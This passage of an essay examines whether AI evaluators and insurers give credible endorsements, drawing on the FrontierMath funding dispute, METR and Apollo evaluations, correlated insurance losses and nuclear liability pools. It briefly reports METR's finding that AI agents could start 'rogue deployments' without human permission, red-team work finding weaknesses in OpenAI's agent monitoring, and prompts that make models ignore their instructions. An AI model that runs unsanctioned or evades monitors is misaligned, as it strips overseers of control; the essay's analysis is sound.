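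Operators also have reason to care about one another's plants because a serious accident at one could turn the public against all of them. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to similarly damage AI developers' shared reputation.

The mortgage and nuclear cases suggest that a validator's tie to a developer makes its endorsement more believable if the people who decide whether to endorse would bear the losses from a false endorsement, and less believable if they share in the developer's gains.

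### Could the members collude?

The members of a mutual might agree to let one another skip proper safeguards, but they could lose money by doing so because they would pay for the extra leaks themselves. Suppose the safeguards cost each of the ten developers $1 million a year and reduce its yearly chance of a $50 million leak from 6 to 3 per cent. If the mutual pays for every leak, the safeguards save it an average of $1.5 million a year per member, so skipping them would leave each member $500,000 a year worse off.

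Each member would still prefer to be the only one that skips the safeguards, because its own safeguards save it just a tenth of $1.5 million, far less than they cost. The mutual therefore has to inspect its members and be able to surcharge or expel them.

Collusion becomes profitable when victims often go unpaid. If victims collect after only half of the leaks, the safeguards save $750,000 per member and cost $1 million. All ten developers would then gain by approving one another's unsafe agents, and gain more by making leaks harder to prove. The rule therefore also requires that the members as a group cannot escape the losses. NEIL meets this condition fairly well because it insures its members' own plants, and an owner whose reactor is wrecked will certainly make a claim. Developers may escape losses from leaked addresses because the shoppers affected may never find out.

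Outsiders with money at risk can make collusion harder. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers plants' liability to the public, says it also runs a pool that reinsures NEIL's American property risks. These reinsurers own no reactors and gain nothing from being lenient with the companies that do.

AI developers compete for the same customers, so members of an AI mutual might refuse to insure a new rival with a perfectly safe product, and might be reluctant to let a competitor's inspectors see their systems. Such rivalry matters less to power companies, many of which have served separate regions. On the other hand, competitors are less likely than friends to overlook one another's faults. Trout favours a specialised insurer for the leading developers, ideally a mutual, and would bar pure captives.

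Even an honest mutual may be of little use to a buyer. INPO keeps its grades private, which probably makes operators more open with its inspectors, but outsiders learn only that a plant is a member. A retailer would need an AI mutual to publish its grades, or at least the premium it charges each member.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, announced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. A single problem can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The benchmark measures what models can do rather than whether they are safe, but nearly all the problems are secret, so the public can't check the results and has to trust them, just as the retailer has to trust an auditor.

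OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark used to test its own models as well as others. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

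Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. It then disclosed the partnership without explaining who owned the problems or could see them. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, argued that most people had assumed that the problems would stay fully private and that only Epoch AI would run the test.

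Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. The contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling them that an AI company had sponsored the work, but its director, Jaime Sevilla, admits in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI told only those who asked.

OpenAI could have used the problems to train its models or to choose between versions of them. Nobody has shown that it did, but readers could not rule it out. Sevilla accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in its models' scores. This doubt does not apply to the scores of competitors, who never had the solutions. If Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's access at the start, readers could have discounted only the scores it might have affected.

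Epoch AI's remedy was to prepare 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A model that had memorised solutions should do worse on these than on the other 250. With so few problems, though, the comparison can detect only a large advantage. If a model solves about 40 per cent of them, a gap of less than 15 percentage points could easily be chance. OpenAI would also still receive the problems, so it could try to solve them.

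Epoch AI has since become much more open about these ties. It promised to own its future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access to them. It discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside the FrontierMath scores, and Our World in Data mentions the funding when it republishes them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also discloses that xAI paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model and provided computing credits, with no nondisclosure agreement and no say over publication. Epoch AI published Grok 4's score of 2 per cent on the hardest problems. Technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems, so the model may have been somewhat better than that. Still, a validator that publishes a paying client's low score gives readers a reason to believe the high scores it reports.

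### Evaluators that need access

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, takes unusual care to avoid developers' money. It relies mainly on donations, accepts no payment for evaluations, and turns down gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. METR's *Updates* report commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it has little need for developers' fees. But METR accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of developers' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering.

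A validator can replace a developer's money more easily than access to its models, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports and labels twelve as partnerships with developers. The three without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which anyone could download.

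METR has described how this dependence affects its work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, but each could redact information about itself or withdraw without its participation being made public. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced these terms and made it slower to challenge redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

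For readers, the most important term is that a company could withdraw silently. If METR had named the participants at the start, a company that withdrew would have looked as if it had something to hide, like Grossman's seller who leaves the label off the box. Under the actual terms, readers could not have distinguished a company that withdrew from one that METR had never approached.

The report still contained bad news. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. This finding applied to the whole industry, so it didn't single out a company that might then refuse to cooperate. But METR has also criticized individual companies. In October 2026 it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks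 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found a number of new weaknesses. OpenAI could use those findings to fix the weaknesses, so a finding that a model was too dangerous to release would be a harder test of the relationship.

METR also prototyped the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of capability, and many developers have since adopted policies built on it. METR now reviews parts of Anthropic's risk reports. It probably understands such policies better than most reviewers, but having helped develop the approach, it may be slower to conclude that the whole approach is flawed.

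Outsiders cannot be sure they see every tie. METR promises to disclose, in its reports on companies, any conflict of interest it has not managed to remove. But METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says its six levels of confidentiality also cover information about its funding and its relationships with developers.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers or users, takes the opposite view of fees and generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay the market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from those companies. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

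A fee that is the same whatever the result gives Apollo no reason to prefer a favourable one, as with the auditors in Gujarat, but the prospect of future business still gives it a reason. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a for-profit public benefit corporation with outside investors. It would continue to evaluate frontier developers while selling tools that monitor AI agents, initially to companies at the forefront of building or using them. Apollo could therefore evaluate a company that also buys its software.

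In the earlier example, the evaluator stood to lose $10 million in future profit, and half of leaks were traced to it. If its fee did not depend on the result, but a harsh verdict would cost it $1 million in software sales to the developer, its threshold would be 1 / (0.5 × 10), or 20 per cent, compared with almost zero without those sales. Apollo's published rules cover grants and investments but do not mention product sales. Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put Apollo's mission first. That director could object to a lenient evaluation only if they knew about it.

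Better access can make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. Apollo Research argued in autumn 2026 that meaningful outside testing requires evaluators who work inside a developer with the same access as its employees. These evaluators would see far more than an outsider could, but would also lose more if the developer ended their access. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. A developer could further reduce the pressure on evaluators by guaranteeing their access for several years, whatever they find.

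Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pay evaluators through a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No single developer could then punish a harsh report by withholding its fee, although the developers could still do so together. NEIL's members are careful because they pay for one another's accidents. The fund's contributors would share only the cost of the tests, so a developer would lose little if an evaluator went easy on a rival.

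## Correlated portfolios: when every endorsement fails at once

Suppose the retailer finds an insurer that has no ties to the developer and has sold a $50 million policy that plainly covers leaks. The policy is still weak evidence if the insurer has sold ninety-nine others like it and one flaw could trigger them all. The insurer would then run out of money before paying every claim in full, so a careless endorsement would cost it much less than the policy limit suggests.

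Those hundred policies are a correlated portfolio, a set of endorsements, policies or investments that lose value together from one cause. Investments can distort a validator's judgment in a different way. An insurer that owns AI companies' shares and data centre debt gains when the industry does well, so it may be reluctant to report bad news about a developer even if it could easily pay every claim.

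### One hundred policies and one cause

Suppose each of the 100 policies has a 1 per cent yearly chance of a full $50 million loss, and the insurer has $500 million to pay claims. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect an average of one a year, or $50 million in claims. It can afford ten in a year, and the chance of more than ten is below one in 100 million.

Suppose that all the agents share a flaw, and that attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of exploiting it everywhere. The insurer would then owe $5 billion but could pay only $500 million, so it would lose $5 million per policy instead of $50 million. It therefore expects to pay only $5 million a year, although each client is as likely to have a leak as before.

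If the premium is $600,000 and the insurer accepts every valid claim, its endorsement threshold rises from 1.2 per cent (0.6 / 50) to 12 per cent (0.6 / 5). Real portfolios lie between these extremes.

| Share of each policy's risk that comes from the common flaw | Insurer's average payment per leak | Endorsement threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | 1.2% |
| Half | $27.5 million | 2.2% |
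| Nine-tenths | $9.5 million | 6.3% |
| All | $5 million | 12% |

These averages understate the insurer's incentive to sell one more policy. Once it has sold ten, claims from the common flaw would already exhaust everything it has. If that flaw is the only danger, an eleventh policy brings in another premium without adding to the insurer's possible loss, so it is profitable at any probability of a leak. The other clients bear the cost, because they would have to share the same $500 million with one more claimant.

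The insurer's owners also lose its future business if it fails. If that business is worth $1 billion, their loss comes to $15 million per policy and the threshold becomes 4 per cent, which is still more than three times the threshold with independent losses. Regulators can require more capital against losses that occur together, but only if somebody has noticed that the policies' losses share a cause.

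### Ambac, MBIA and AIG

The bond insurers Ambac and MBIA are the main counterexample to the view that capital at risk is enough to make an endorsement credible. The bonds they guaranteed took on their AAA ratings. They built their business on municipal bonds and later guaranteed mortgage securities as well. Together they guaranteed $1.2 trillion of debt, according to *Monoline hangover* (Thornhill, 2008).

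Their capital was small by comparison. Naked Capitalism's *MBIA, Ambac* (2008), a blog post from that January, put the principal and interest that Ambac had guaranteed at 143 times its capital, so losses of 0.7 per cent of that amount would have used up all its capital. Ambac's yearly premiums came to about 0.21 per cent of its exposure. At that price, an insurer that could always pay in full would lose money if it expected more than one total loss per 480 bonds each year. But an insurer that can lose no more than 0.7 per cent of its exposure would break even if the whole portfolio had a 30 per cent chance of collapsing each year (0.21 / 0.7).

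That figure exaggerates the danger. Municipal bonds were unlikely to collapse along with mortgages, and a guarantor covers missed payments over many years instead of all at once. Ambac's owners also had a valuable business to lose. Still, the premium looked like a judgment that losses were very unlikely, and the capital behind it was too small to support that reading.

Early in 2008 both companies raised new capital to keep their AAA ratings. Ambac (2008) told investors that it had raised $1.5 billion, mostly by selling shares at $6.75 each, and had put more than $1.3 billion of it into its insurance subsidiary. *Ambac, MBIA finally succumb to S&P downgrade, Moody's to follow suit* reports that MBIA then lost $2.4 billion in the first quarter and Ambac lost $1.66 billion. In June S&P took away both AAA ratings. According to *S&P downgrades Ambac and MBIA*, the yearly cost of five-year protection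 against a default by Ambac's insurance subsidiary rose within about a week from 9.57 to 15.88 per cent of the sum covered. That was roughly 75 times the average premium Ambac charged for its own guarantees. By the end of June Ambac's shares traded at $1.34, so investors who had paid $6.75 had lost four-fifths of their money.

The downgrades forced Ambac's investment and derivatives businesses to post large amounts of collateral, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2008, which also disclosed that Ambac had sold almost no new guarantees since November 2007. Ambac also owned some of the kind of securities it insured. *Bleak prospects for monolines* attributes a later quarterly loss of $2.4 billion mainly to mortgage securities that Ambac had guaranteed and to mortgage and municipal securities that it owned. In 2010 Wisconsin's insurance regulator suspended payments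 on many of Ambac's mortgage-related policies, and the parent company filed for bankruptcy.

In 2006, the endorsements of an insured mortgage security were less independent than they seemed to a buyer. The insurer backed the security and rating agencies rated it, but the same agencies also rated the insurer, and they judged how much capital it needed partly by their view of the mortgages. On its second-quarter call in 2008, Ambac said its capital exceeded what Moody's model required for a AAA rating. By the time Ambac filed its annual report, Moody's had cut the insurance subsidiary to Baa1, seven steps below AAA.

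Bergstresser and colleagues found that bond insurers had been good at choosing municipalities. But the skill of Ambac and MBIA, which were among the largest of these insurers, did not carry over to securities that depended on national house prices. A town that had paid for an Ambac guarantee on a sound bond was left with a weak guarantee after Ambac lost money on mortgages that had nothing to do with the town.

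It is hard to say how far thin capital caused the bad guarantees. Thornhill reports that some bond insurers stayed out of mortgage-based CDOs and kept their ratings, while others believed they could withstand the losses. The second group might have issued the same guarantees with ten times the capital. But more capital would have paid more claims and given the owners more reason to question that belief.

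The insurance group AIG made a similar bet through credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller covers the buyer's loss if a debt defaults. Its swaps exposed it to about $79 billion of mortgage-related securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that AIG had sold them without putting up initial collateral, setting aside capital or hedging. As the securities lost value and agencies downgraded AIG, the contracts required it to hand over cash it did not have. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took nearly 80 per cent of the company in return. The buyers got their money, but AIG, the validator in this case, could not have paid them by itself.

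### What a hundred AI agents have in common

A portfolio of a hundred insured AI sales agents can look well spread, with different developers, customers and premiums, even if the agents all run on three or four underlying models. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted in The Royal Gazette, warns that a serious defect in one popular model could lead thousands of unconnected policyholders to make claims. Insurers limit their hurricane losses by selling policies on several coasts, but Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* explains that AI failures have no natural boundaries in place or time.

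How much of the risk is shared depends on the harm. If one developer leaves a customer database open to the internet, as in the case Fowler found, other developers' databases are no less secure as a result. If attackers find wording that makes the underlying model ignore its instructions, they can try it the same day on every agent built on that model. An insurer might therefore put the first kind of leak near the top row of the table and the second kind near the bottom.

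Outages are the clearest case of shared losses so far. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites industry estimates that a failure at one large technology provider in November 2025 cost between $5 billion and $15 billion. But outages are an imperfect guide to leaks, because an outage hits every customer at once, while attackers may exploit a leak in one company and never discover it in another.

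Using several model providers may reduce risk less than it seems to. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even where clients use different providers. The systems may share hidden weaknesses (Cueto, 2026, *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*). Wording that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes defeats another's. Gallagher Re adds that developers may make their models more alike by tuning them to score well on the same narrow benchmarks.

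Brokers and insurers stand to gain from these warnings because they sell advice and cover for the risks they describe. The Bank of England sells no insurance, but its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, made a similar point about finance. It said that advances in AI agents and freely downloadable models were deepening links across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". The mechanism is therefore fairly well established, but its probability is uncertain, so an insurer would have to guess which row of the table applies to it.

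### Caps, reinsurance and diversification

An insurer with $500 million could refuse to sell more than ten $50 million policies on any one model. If a flaw in that model triggered all ten, the insurer could still pay in full, so each policy would again expose it to a $50 million loss. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re and Armilla, which sells AI insurance, recommend something close to this. According to Asia Insurance Review, they advise underwriters to look at how much of the portfolio depends on shared models, as well as at each client's own precautions.

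To apply such a cap, the insurer has to know which model each client uses. The cyber-risk firm KYND reports that companies often introduce AI tools without telling their insurers (Mixides, 2026, *KYND warns insurers of growing hidden AI accumulation risk*), though KYND sells insurers a way to find this out. A developer can also switch models in the middle of a policy year. And if Zurich's researchers are right, a cap for each provider would miss weaknesses that several providers' models share.

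Some insurers might prefer to cap what they pay for any one cause. A $500 million limit across all hundred policies would keep the insurer solvent, but each client would still get only $5 million after a common failure, and the threshold would still be 12 per cent. A retailer should therefore ask whether its supplier has a policy limit to itself or shares it with the insurer's other clients.

A reinsurer with $20 billion of capital could pay the $4.5 billion that the insurer cannot. But if it has reinsured ten such insurers, whose clients all use the same model, it would owe $45 billion for one flaw. Ambac's annual report listed "large single exposures to reinsurers" among the company's risks. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for correlated AI losses that private companies cannot absorb. With that backstop, victims could collect, but the insurer would still lose only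 $5 million per policy, so its endorsement would be no more credible.

A large general insurer is in a better position than a specialist. If it holds $50 billion against cars, houses and ships, it can pay $5 billion of AI claims, and each AI policy exposes it to the full limit. But Trout finds that specialists usually do more to reduce risk, so a buyer may have to choose between an insurer that looks closely at the risk and one that can certainly pay. The general insurer's other business may also be less separate from its AI policies than it seems. According to Global Reinsurance, the Swiss Re Institute expects that AI losses could build up across cyber, liability and business-interruption policies.

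Trout accepts that pooling works badly for rare, severe risks, and argues that this is why insurers would work hard to reduce them. An insurer that cannot spread such a risk can control its losses only by studying what would cause them, monitoring its clients and insisting on safeguards. This argument is plausible for an insurer that expects to survive the loss and pay for it. Ambac's record counts against it as a general rule, since Ambac misjudged mortgages even though such a mistake threatened the whole company.

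An article from the Oxford Martin School argues that insurers use fewer risk models than they could, partly because of competition and regulation, so much of the industry makes the same mistakes at the same time. A retailer would therefore learn little more from five policies priced with the same testing software than from one.

### Moody's and its shareholders' other investments

Even a validator that can pay may not want to issue a harsh verdict that would hurt investments it or its owners hold. Moody's is a good test because it became a separate listed company in October 2000 and acquired two large, stable shareholders. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment group, and the asset manager Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5 per cent of it from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated bonds more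 favourably than S&P or Fitch did when the issuer was an important investment of either shareholder.

Like the study by Jiang and colleagues, the 2015 draft *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* compared different agencies' ratings of the same bonds, in this case 9,550 new ones. It found that, relative to S&P, Moody's favoured companies its shareholders had invested in, by an average of 0.467 notches. The favour grew with the size of the investment and how long the shareholder had held it. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's was 71 days slower for these companies, but it was no quicker to upgrade them. A full notch was worth about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond, so the average favour was worth a little under half that.

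Moody's did not favour the same issuers before it became a listed company, so it is unlikely that Berkshire and Davis simply liked the kind of company that Moody's also liked. Kedia and colleagues found no sign that these companies were less likely to default, or that investors in credit default swaps reacted more to Moody's rating changes for them. Either finding would have suggested that the higher ratings were more accurate because Moody's had learned more about the companies through its shareholders.

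A later paper, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, built a comparison from other companies' ratings and also found lasting inflation for firms affiliated with Berkshire. Kedia and colleagues found weak evidence of the same behaviour at S&P, whose parent company had a comparable shareholder only briefly.

None of this shows how the influence reached Moody's analysts, or whether anybody asked for it. Moody's was also willing to publicly downgrade Berkshire, its largest shareholder, which lost its AAA rating in April 2009, as McIntyre (2009) describes in *Buffett & Berkshire*. But favouritism would be easier to sustain in the bond ratings of Berkshire's portfolio companies, where a difference of half a notch would attract less attention than a downgrade of Berkshire itself.

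### Insurers with money in AI

Moody's itself had nothing invested in the companies it favoured. An insurer that owns AI shares or data centre debt has a more direct interest. Suppose it holds $2 billion of these assets, and publicly refusing to insure a leading developer would cut their value by 0.5 per cent, or $10 million. In the earlier example, with a $1.5 million premium, a $50 million limit and half of harms leading to payment, the threshold would rise from 6 per cent to 46 per cent (11.5 / 25).

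Most refusals are private and don't move prices, so in those cases the holdings don't change the threshold. Like the fund that owns shares in the developer, the insurer has a reason to press for flaws to be fixed. But it may prefer to have a flaw fixed quietly rather than warn anyone else. A retailer has most reason to worry about this when the validator publishes its verdicts and the developer is large enough to affect share prices across the industry.

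Insurers can hardly avoid some exposure to the AI industry. The Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). An insurer that bought a cross-section of that year's corporate bonds would have lent the industry a noticeable sum without choosing to. Some insurers also own AI companies' shares. Berkshire, which owns several large insurers and a stake in Moody's, reported holding about $4.3 billion of shares in Google's parent company at the end of September 2025, less than 2 per cent of its share portfolio.

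Data centre debt worries regulators more. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the NAIC has begun to examine the credit risk of the data centre loans that American insurers hold, and is concerned in part about the accuracy of the loans' ratings. Private credit companies own many AI-related assets, and their parent firms often own life insurers. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) argues that the parents use those insurers to dispose of bad loans. If a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, so they have less reason to watch what it invests in.

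These worries are about whether insurers' assets are sound, and are not evidence that any insurer has been lenient with an AI developer to protect its investments. The life insurers that hold such loans also don't usually sell the liability cover that the developer of a sales agent would need. The Moody's study shows that a validator's judgments can be associated with a shareholder's interests, but an underwriter who sets premiums may not know or care what the investment department owns.

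More than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, according to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*, though not all of them have put the exclusions into use. Property and casualty insurers would probably have kept quieter if their main aim were to support the price of AI shares. But a blanket exclusion protects the insurer's own money and doesn't single out any developer, so it is weak evidence of how frankly an insurer would criticise a company whose bonds it owns.

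Researchers could look for bias much as Kedia and colleagues did. They would compare the premiums and exclusions that different insurers offered the same developer, and check whether an insurer's terms became more generous after it invested heavily in AI. Insurers would have to release their quotes, which they normally treat as confidential.

The insurer's holdings also affect how much of each claim it can pay, but much less than the shared flaw does. If a fifth of its $500 million is in AI-related assets that lose half their value when the flaw comes to light, it can pay $450 million. Each of its hundred clients then gets $4.5 million of the promised $50 million, rather than $5 million.

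An insurer can reduce the conflict by keeping its underwriters apart from its investment staff, much as some American banks of the 1920s made their bonds easier to sell by separating underwriting from lending. Diversification also helps, because an insurer that would lose only 0.01 per cent of its capital from bad news about AI has little reason to hide the news. A retailer could ask for two figures: the insurer's AI-related investments as a share of its capital, and the most it would owe if the model behind the sales agent failed for every client at once. To calculate the second, the insurer would have to find out which of its clients use that model.

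## Harms larger than the validator's capital

An insurer can run out of money even if it has sold only one policy. Suppose an insurer has $2 billion and covers a leading AI developer up to that amount. If the developer's model shuts down a power grid and causes $100 billion of damage, the insurer pays $2 billion, the same as it would for $2 billion of damage. It therefore has no more reason to worry about the larger disaster than the smaller one.

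The economist Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in dangerous activities too often. They also have less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of it would cover damages they couldn't have paid themselves. Trout cites strong evidence that companies behave this way when they might have to pay for environmental damage.

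Shavell's reasoning about those who cause harm also applies to those who vouch for them. In the threshold model, L is the smaller of the harm and the money the validator could lose. Insuring a developer with few assets therefore corrects the incentives only up to the amount the insurer can pay.

### What the endorsement still shows

Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is one in 1,000, and the insurer would certainly have to pay if it happened. A $2 billion policy then costs the insurer an average of $2 million a year, so an annual premium of $5 million leaves a comfortable profit.

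| Damage if the disaster happens | Insurer's average yearly loss | Average yearly damage the policy leaves unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 million | $0 |
| $2 billion | $2 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $2 million | $18 million |
| $100 billion | $2 million | $98 million |

The insurer's threshold is 5 / 2,000, or one in 400. If the insurer investigated properly and has no other business at stake, a reader can infer that the insurer puts the yearly chance of a disaster costing $2 billion or more below one in 400. But the reader can't tell whether the disaster would cost $2 billion or $100 billion, because the same premium is profitable in both cases.

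The insurer also has little reason to ask for precautions. A safeguard that halved the chance of the $100 billion disaster would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year, but save the insurer only $1 million. A safeguard that limited the damage to $10 billion without making the disaster less likely would save the insurer nothing.

Readers can learn something about severity when several insurers split a large risk into layers. Suppose a second insurer covers damage between $2 billion and $4 billion for a yearly premium of $500,000. It would lose money on average if the yearly chance of damage reaching $4 billion were above one in 4,000, so its price is evidence that damage that large is unlikely. Prices provide this evidence only up to the top of the highest layer. If commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, as Trout assumes, readers can't tell from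 their prices whether a disaster would cause $20 billion in damage or $100 billion.

### Harms that surface years later

Asbestos usually makes people ill decades after they breathe in the fibres. Many older liability policies covered injuries that occurred while the policy was in force, no matter when the victim sued. So in the 1990s insurers were still paying claims on policies that long-retired underwriters had sold.

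At Lloyd's of London, investors backed policies for one year at a time. Each year's investors normally closed their accounts by paying a later year's investors to take over any remaining claims. When asbestos claims surged, many of the investors who lost money had joined long after the underwriters sold the policies.

Many liability insurers now sell "claims-made" policies, which pay only if the victim makes a claim while the policy is in force. An insurer that stops renewing before the harm surfaces may owe nothing. If a claim has only a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, the threshold on the $2 billion policy rises from one in 400 to one in 80.

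Delay also reduces the cost of a loss that the insurer does have to pay. At 5 per cent interest, it can cover a $2 billion claim due in 30 years by setting aside about $460 million today. The underwriter who approved the policy will probably have left by then. For slow harms, it therefore matters how long after the policy ends the insurer would still accept a claim.

### What insurers saw coming

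Trout reviewed how insurers priced cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. Insurers did fairly well with dangers they recognised but could not measure precisely, such as reactor accidents, but failed badly with those they had not considered, such as an attack on the scale of September 2001. Rules such as the European Union's already required life insurers to hold capital against pandemics, and COVID-19 hurt them less than it hurt business-interruption insurers.

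The record of cyber insurance looks encouraging. NotPetya, a destructive program that spread worldwide in 2017, cost insurers about $3 billion. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost them between $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024. Neither event seems to have raised premiums much. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies from 2015 to 2017, only about one in twenty had losses greater than its premiums.

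But those events were much smaller than the catastrophes in insurers' models. One 2023 model estimated that a once-in-250-years cyber catastrophe would cost American insurers $30 billion, ten times the cost of NotPetya. Trout thinks published estimates of a cyber catastrophe may differ by up to a factor of ten, even after allowing for different definitions of the loss. So the insurers charged enough for the attacks that happened, but their judgment of how bad an attack could be is still untested.

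Risks are also easier to sort into foreseen and unforeseen in hindsight. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned away asbestos workers. Other insurers went on selling liability cover to asbestos manufacturers for decades. Insurers now recognise AI catastrophe as a danger, but the underwriters of a particular policy may not know what specialists elsewhere have noticed.

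### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

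EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that insurers may lack the relevant expertise. For a reader of endorsements, this is a more serious problem than limited capital. An insurer with too little capital may still judge the probability of a disaster well, but only if it understands the system.

Opposing incentives bias how a prospectus describes risk. Investors find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned them about, so its lawyers have a reason to list remote possibilities. But a company selling shares also has a reason to sound safe, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger considerably. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing includes little about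 the risks to everyone else.

Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short in a much more ordinary case. The company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, and *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. Semafor reported in 2025 that some of the money would come from Anthropic's own funds.

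By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, more than six times what Trout thinks commercial insurers could cover. In a disaster that cost $100 billion, Anthropic would have far more to lose than its insurers, so their approval would add little to the incentive it already has. But Anthropic has not set this money aside for victims, and it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. The developer of the retailer's sales agent, by contrast, probably has an insurer much richer than itself.

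### An industry that pays together

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with nuclear accidents too large for private insurers. The operator of a large American nuclear plant must buy $500 million of liability cover for each site, which American Nuclear Insurers provides. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a retrospective charge of up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the charges together come to roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims.

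The private cover gives American Nuclear Insurers a reason to inspect plants and charge the worse ones more, and the insurer does both. The retrospective charge adds about thirty times as much money for victims, but it doesn't help anyone tell a safe plant from a dangerous one, because every reactor is liable for the same charge however well its operator runs it. Even the operator responsible for an accident pays the same charge per reactor as every other operator.

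Operators have a reason to police one another, since each could owe money for another's accident. But the cap removes any financial reason to care whether an accident costs $16 billion or $160 billion. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that capping liability makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims rather than to prevent catastrophes. The operators would also need more than six years to pay the full charge, so victims would depend on the operators staying solvent.

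A 2025 proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman, which Trout cites, would apply a similar idea to AI. Under shared residual liability, the leading developers would together pay whatever the developer responsible for a catastrophe could not. Suppose five developers have $50 billion each, and one causes $150 billion of damage. It pays its $50 billion, and the other four pay $25 billion each. Each developer then has a reason to worry about the severity of a rival's accident, up to their combined $250 billion. In practice they might have much less, because a catastrophe would probably cut the value of every AI company.

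Making developers legally liable for one another's accidents could lead them to watch one another closely, but their liability would not be an endorsement, because they would have to pay whether or not they trusted a rival's safety claims. Outsiders would learn something about those claims only if the group could inspect a developer's systems, charge that developer more or demand changes based on the inspection, and had to publish its decisions. A competitor might abuse that power, so someone outside the group would have to hear appeals.

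### A government backstop

After September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and the government to share large losses. Under the terms Congress renewed in 2019, the government starts to share losses once insurers' total losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines of business. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest, until total losses for the year reach $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, though the government can recover money later through a surcharge on commercial policies.

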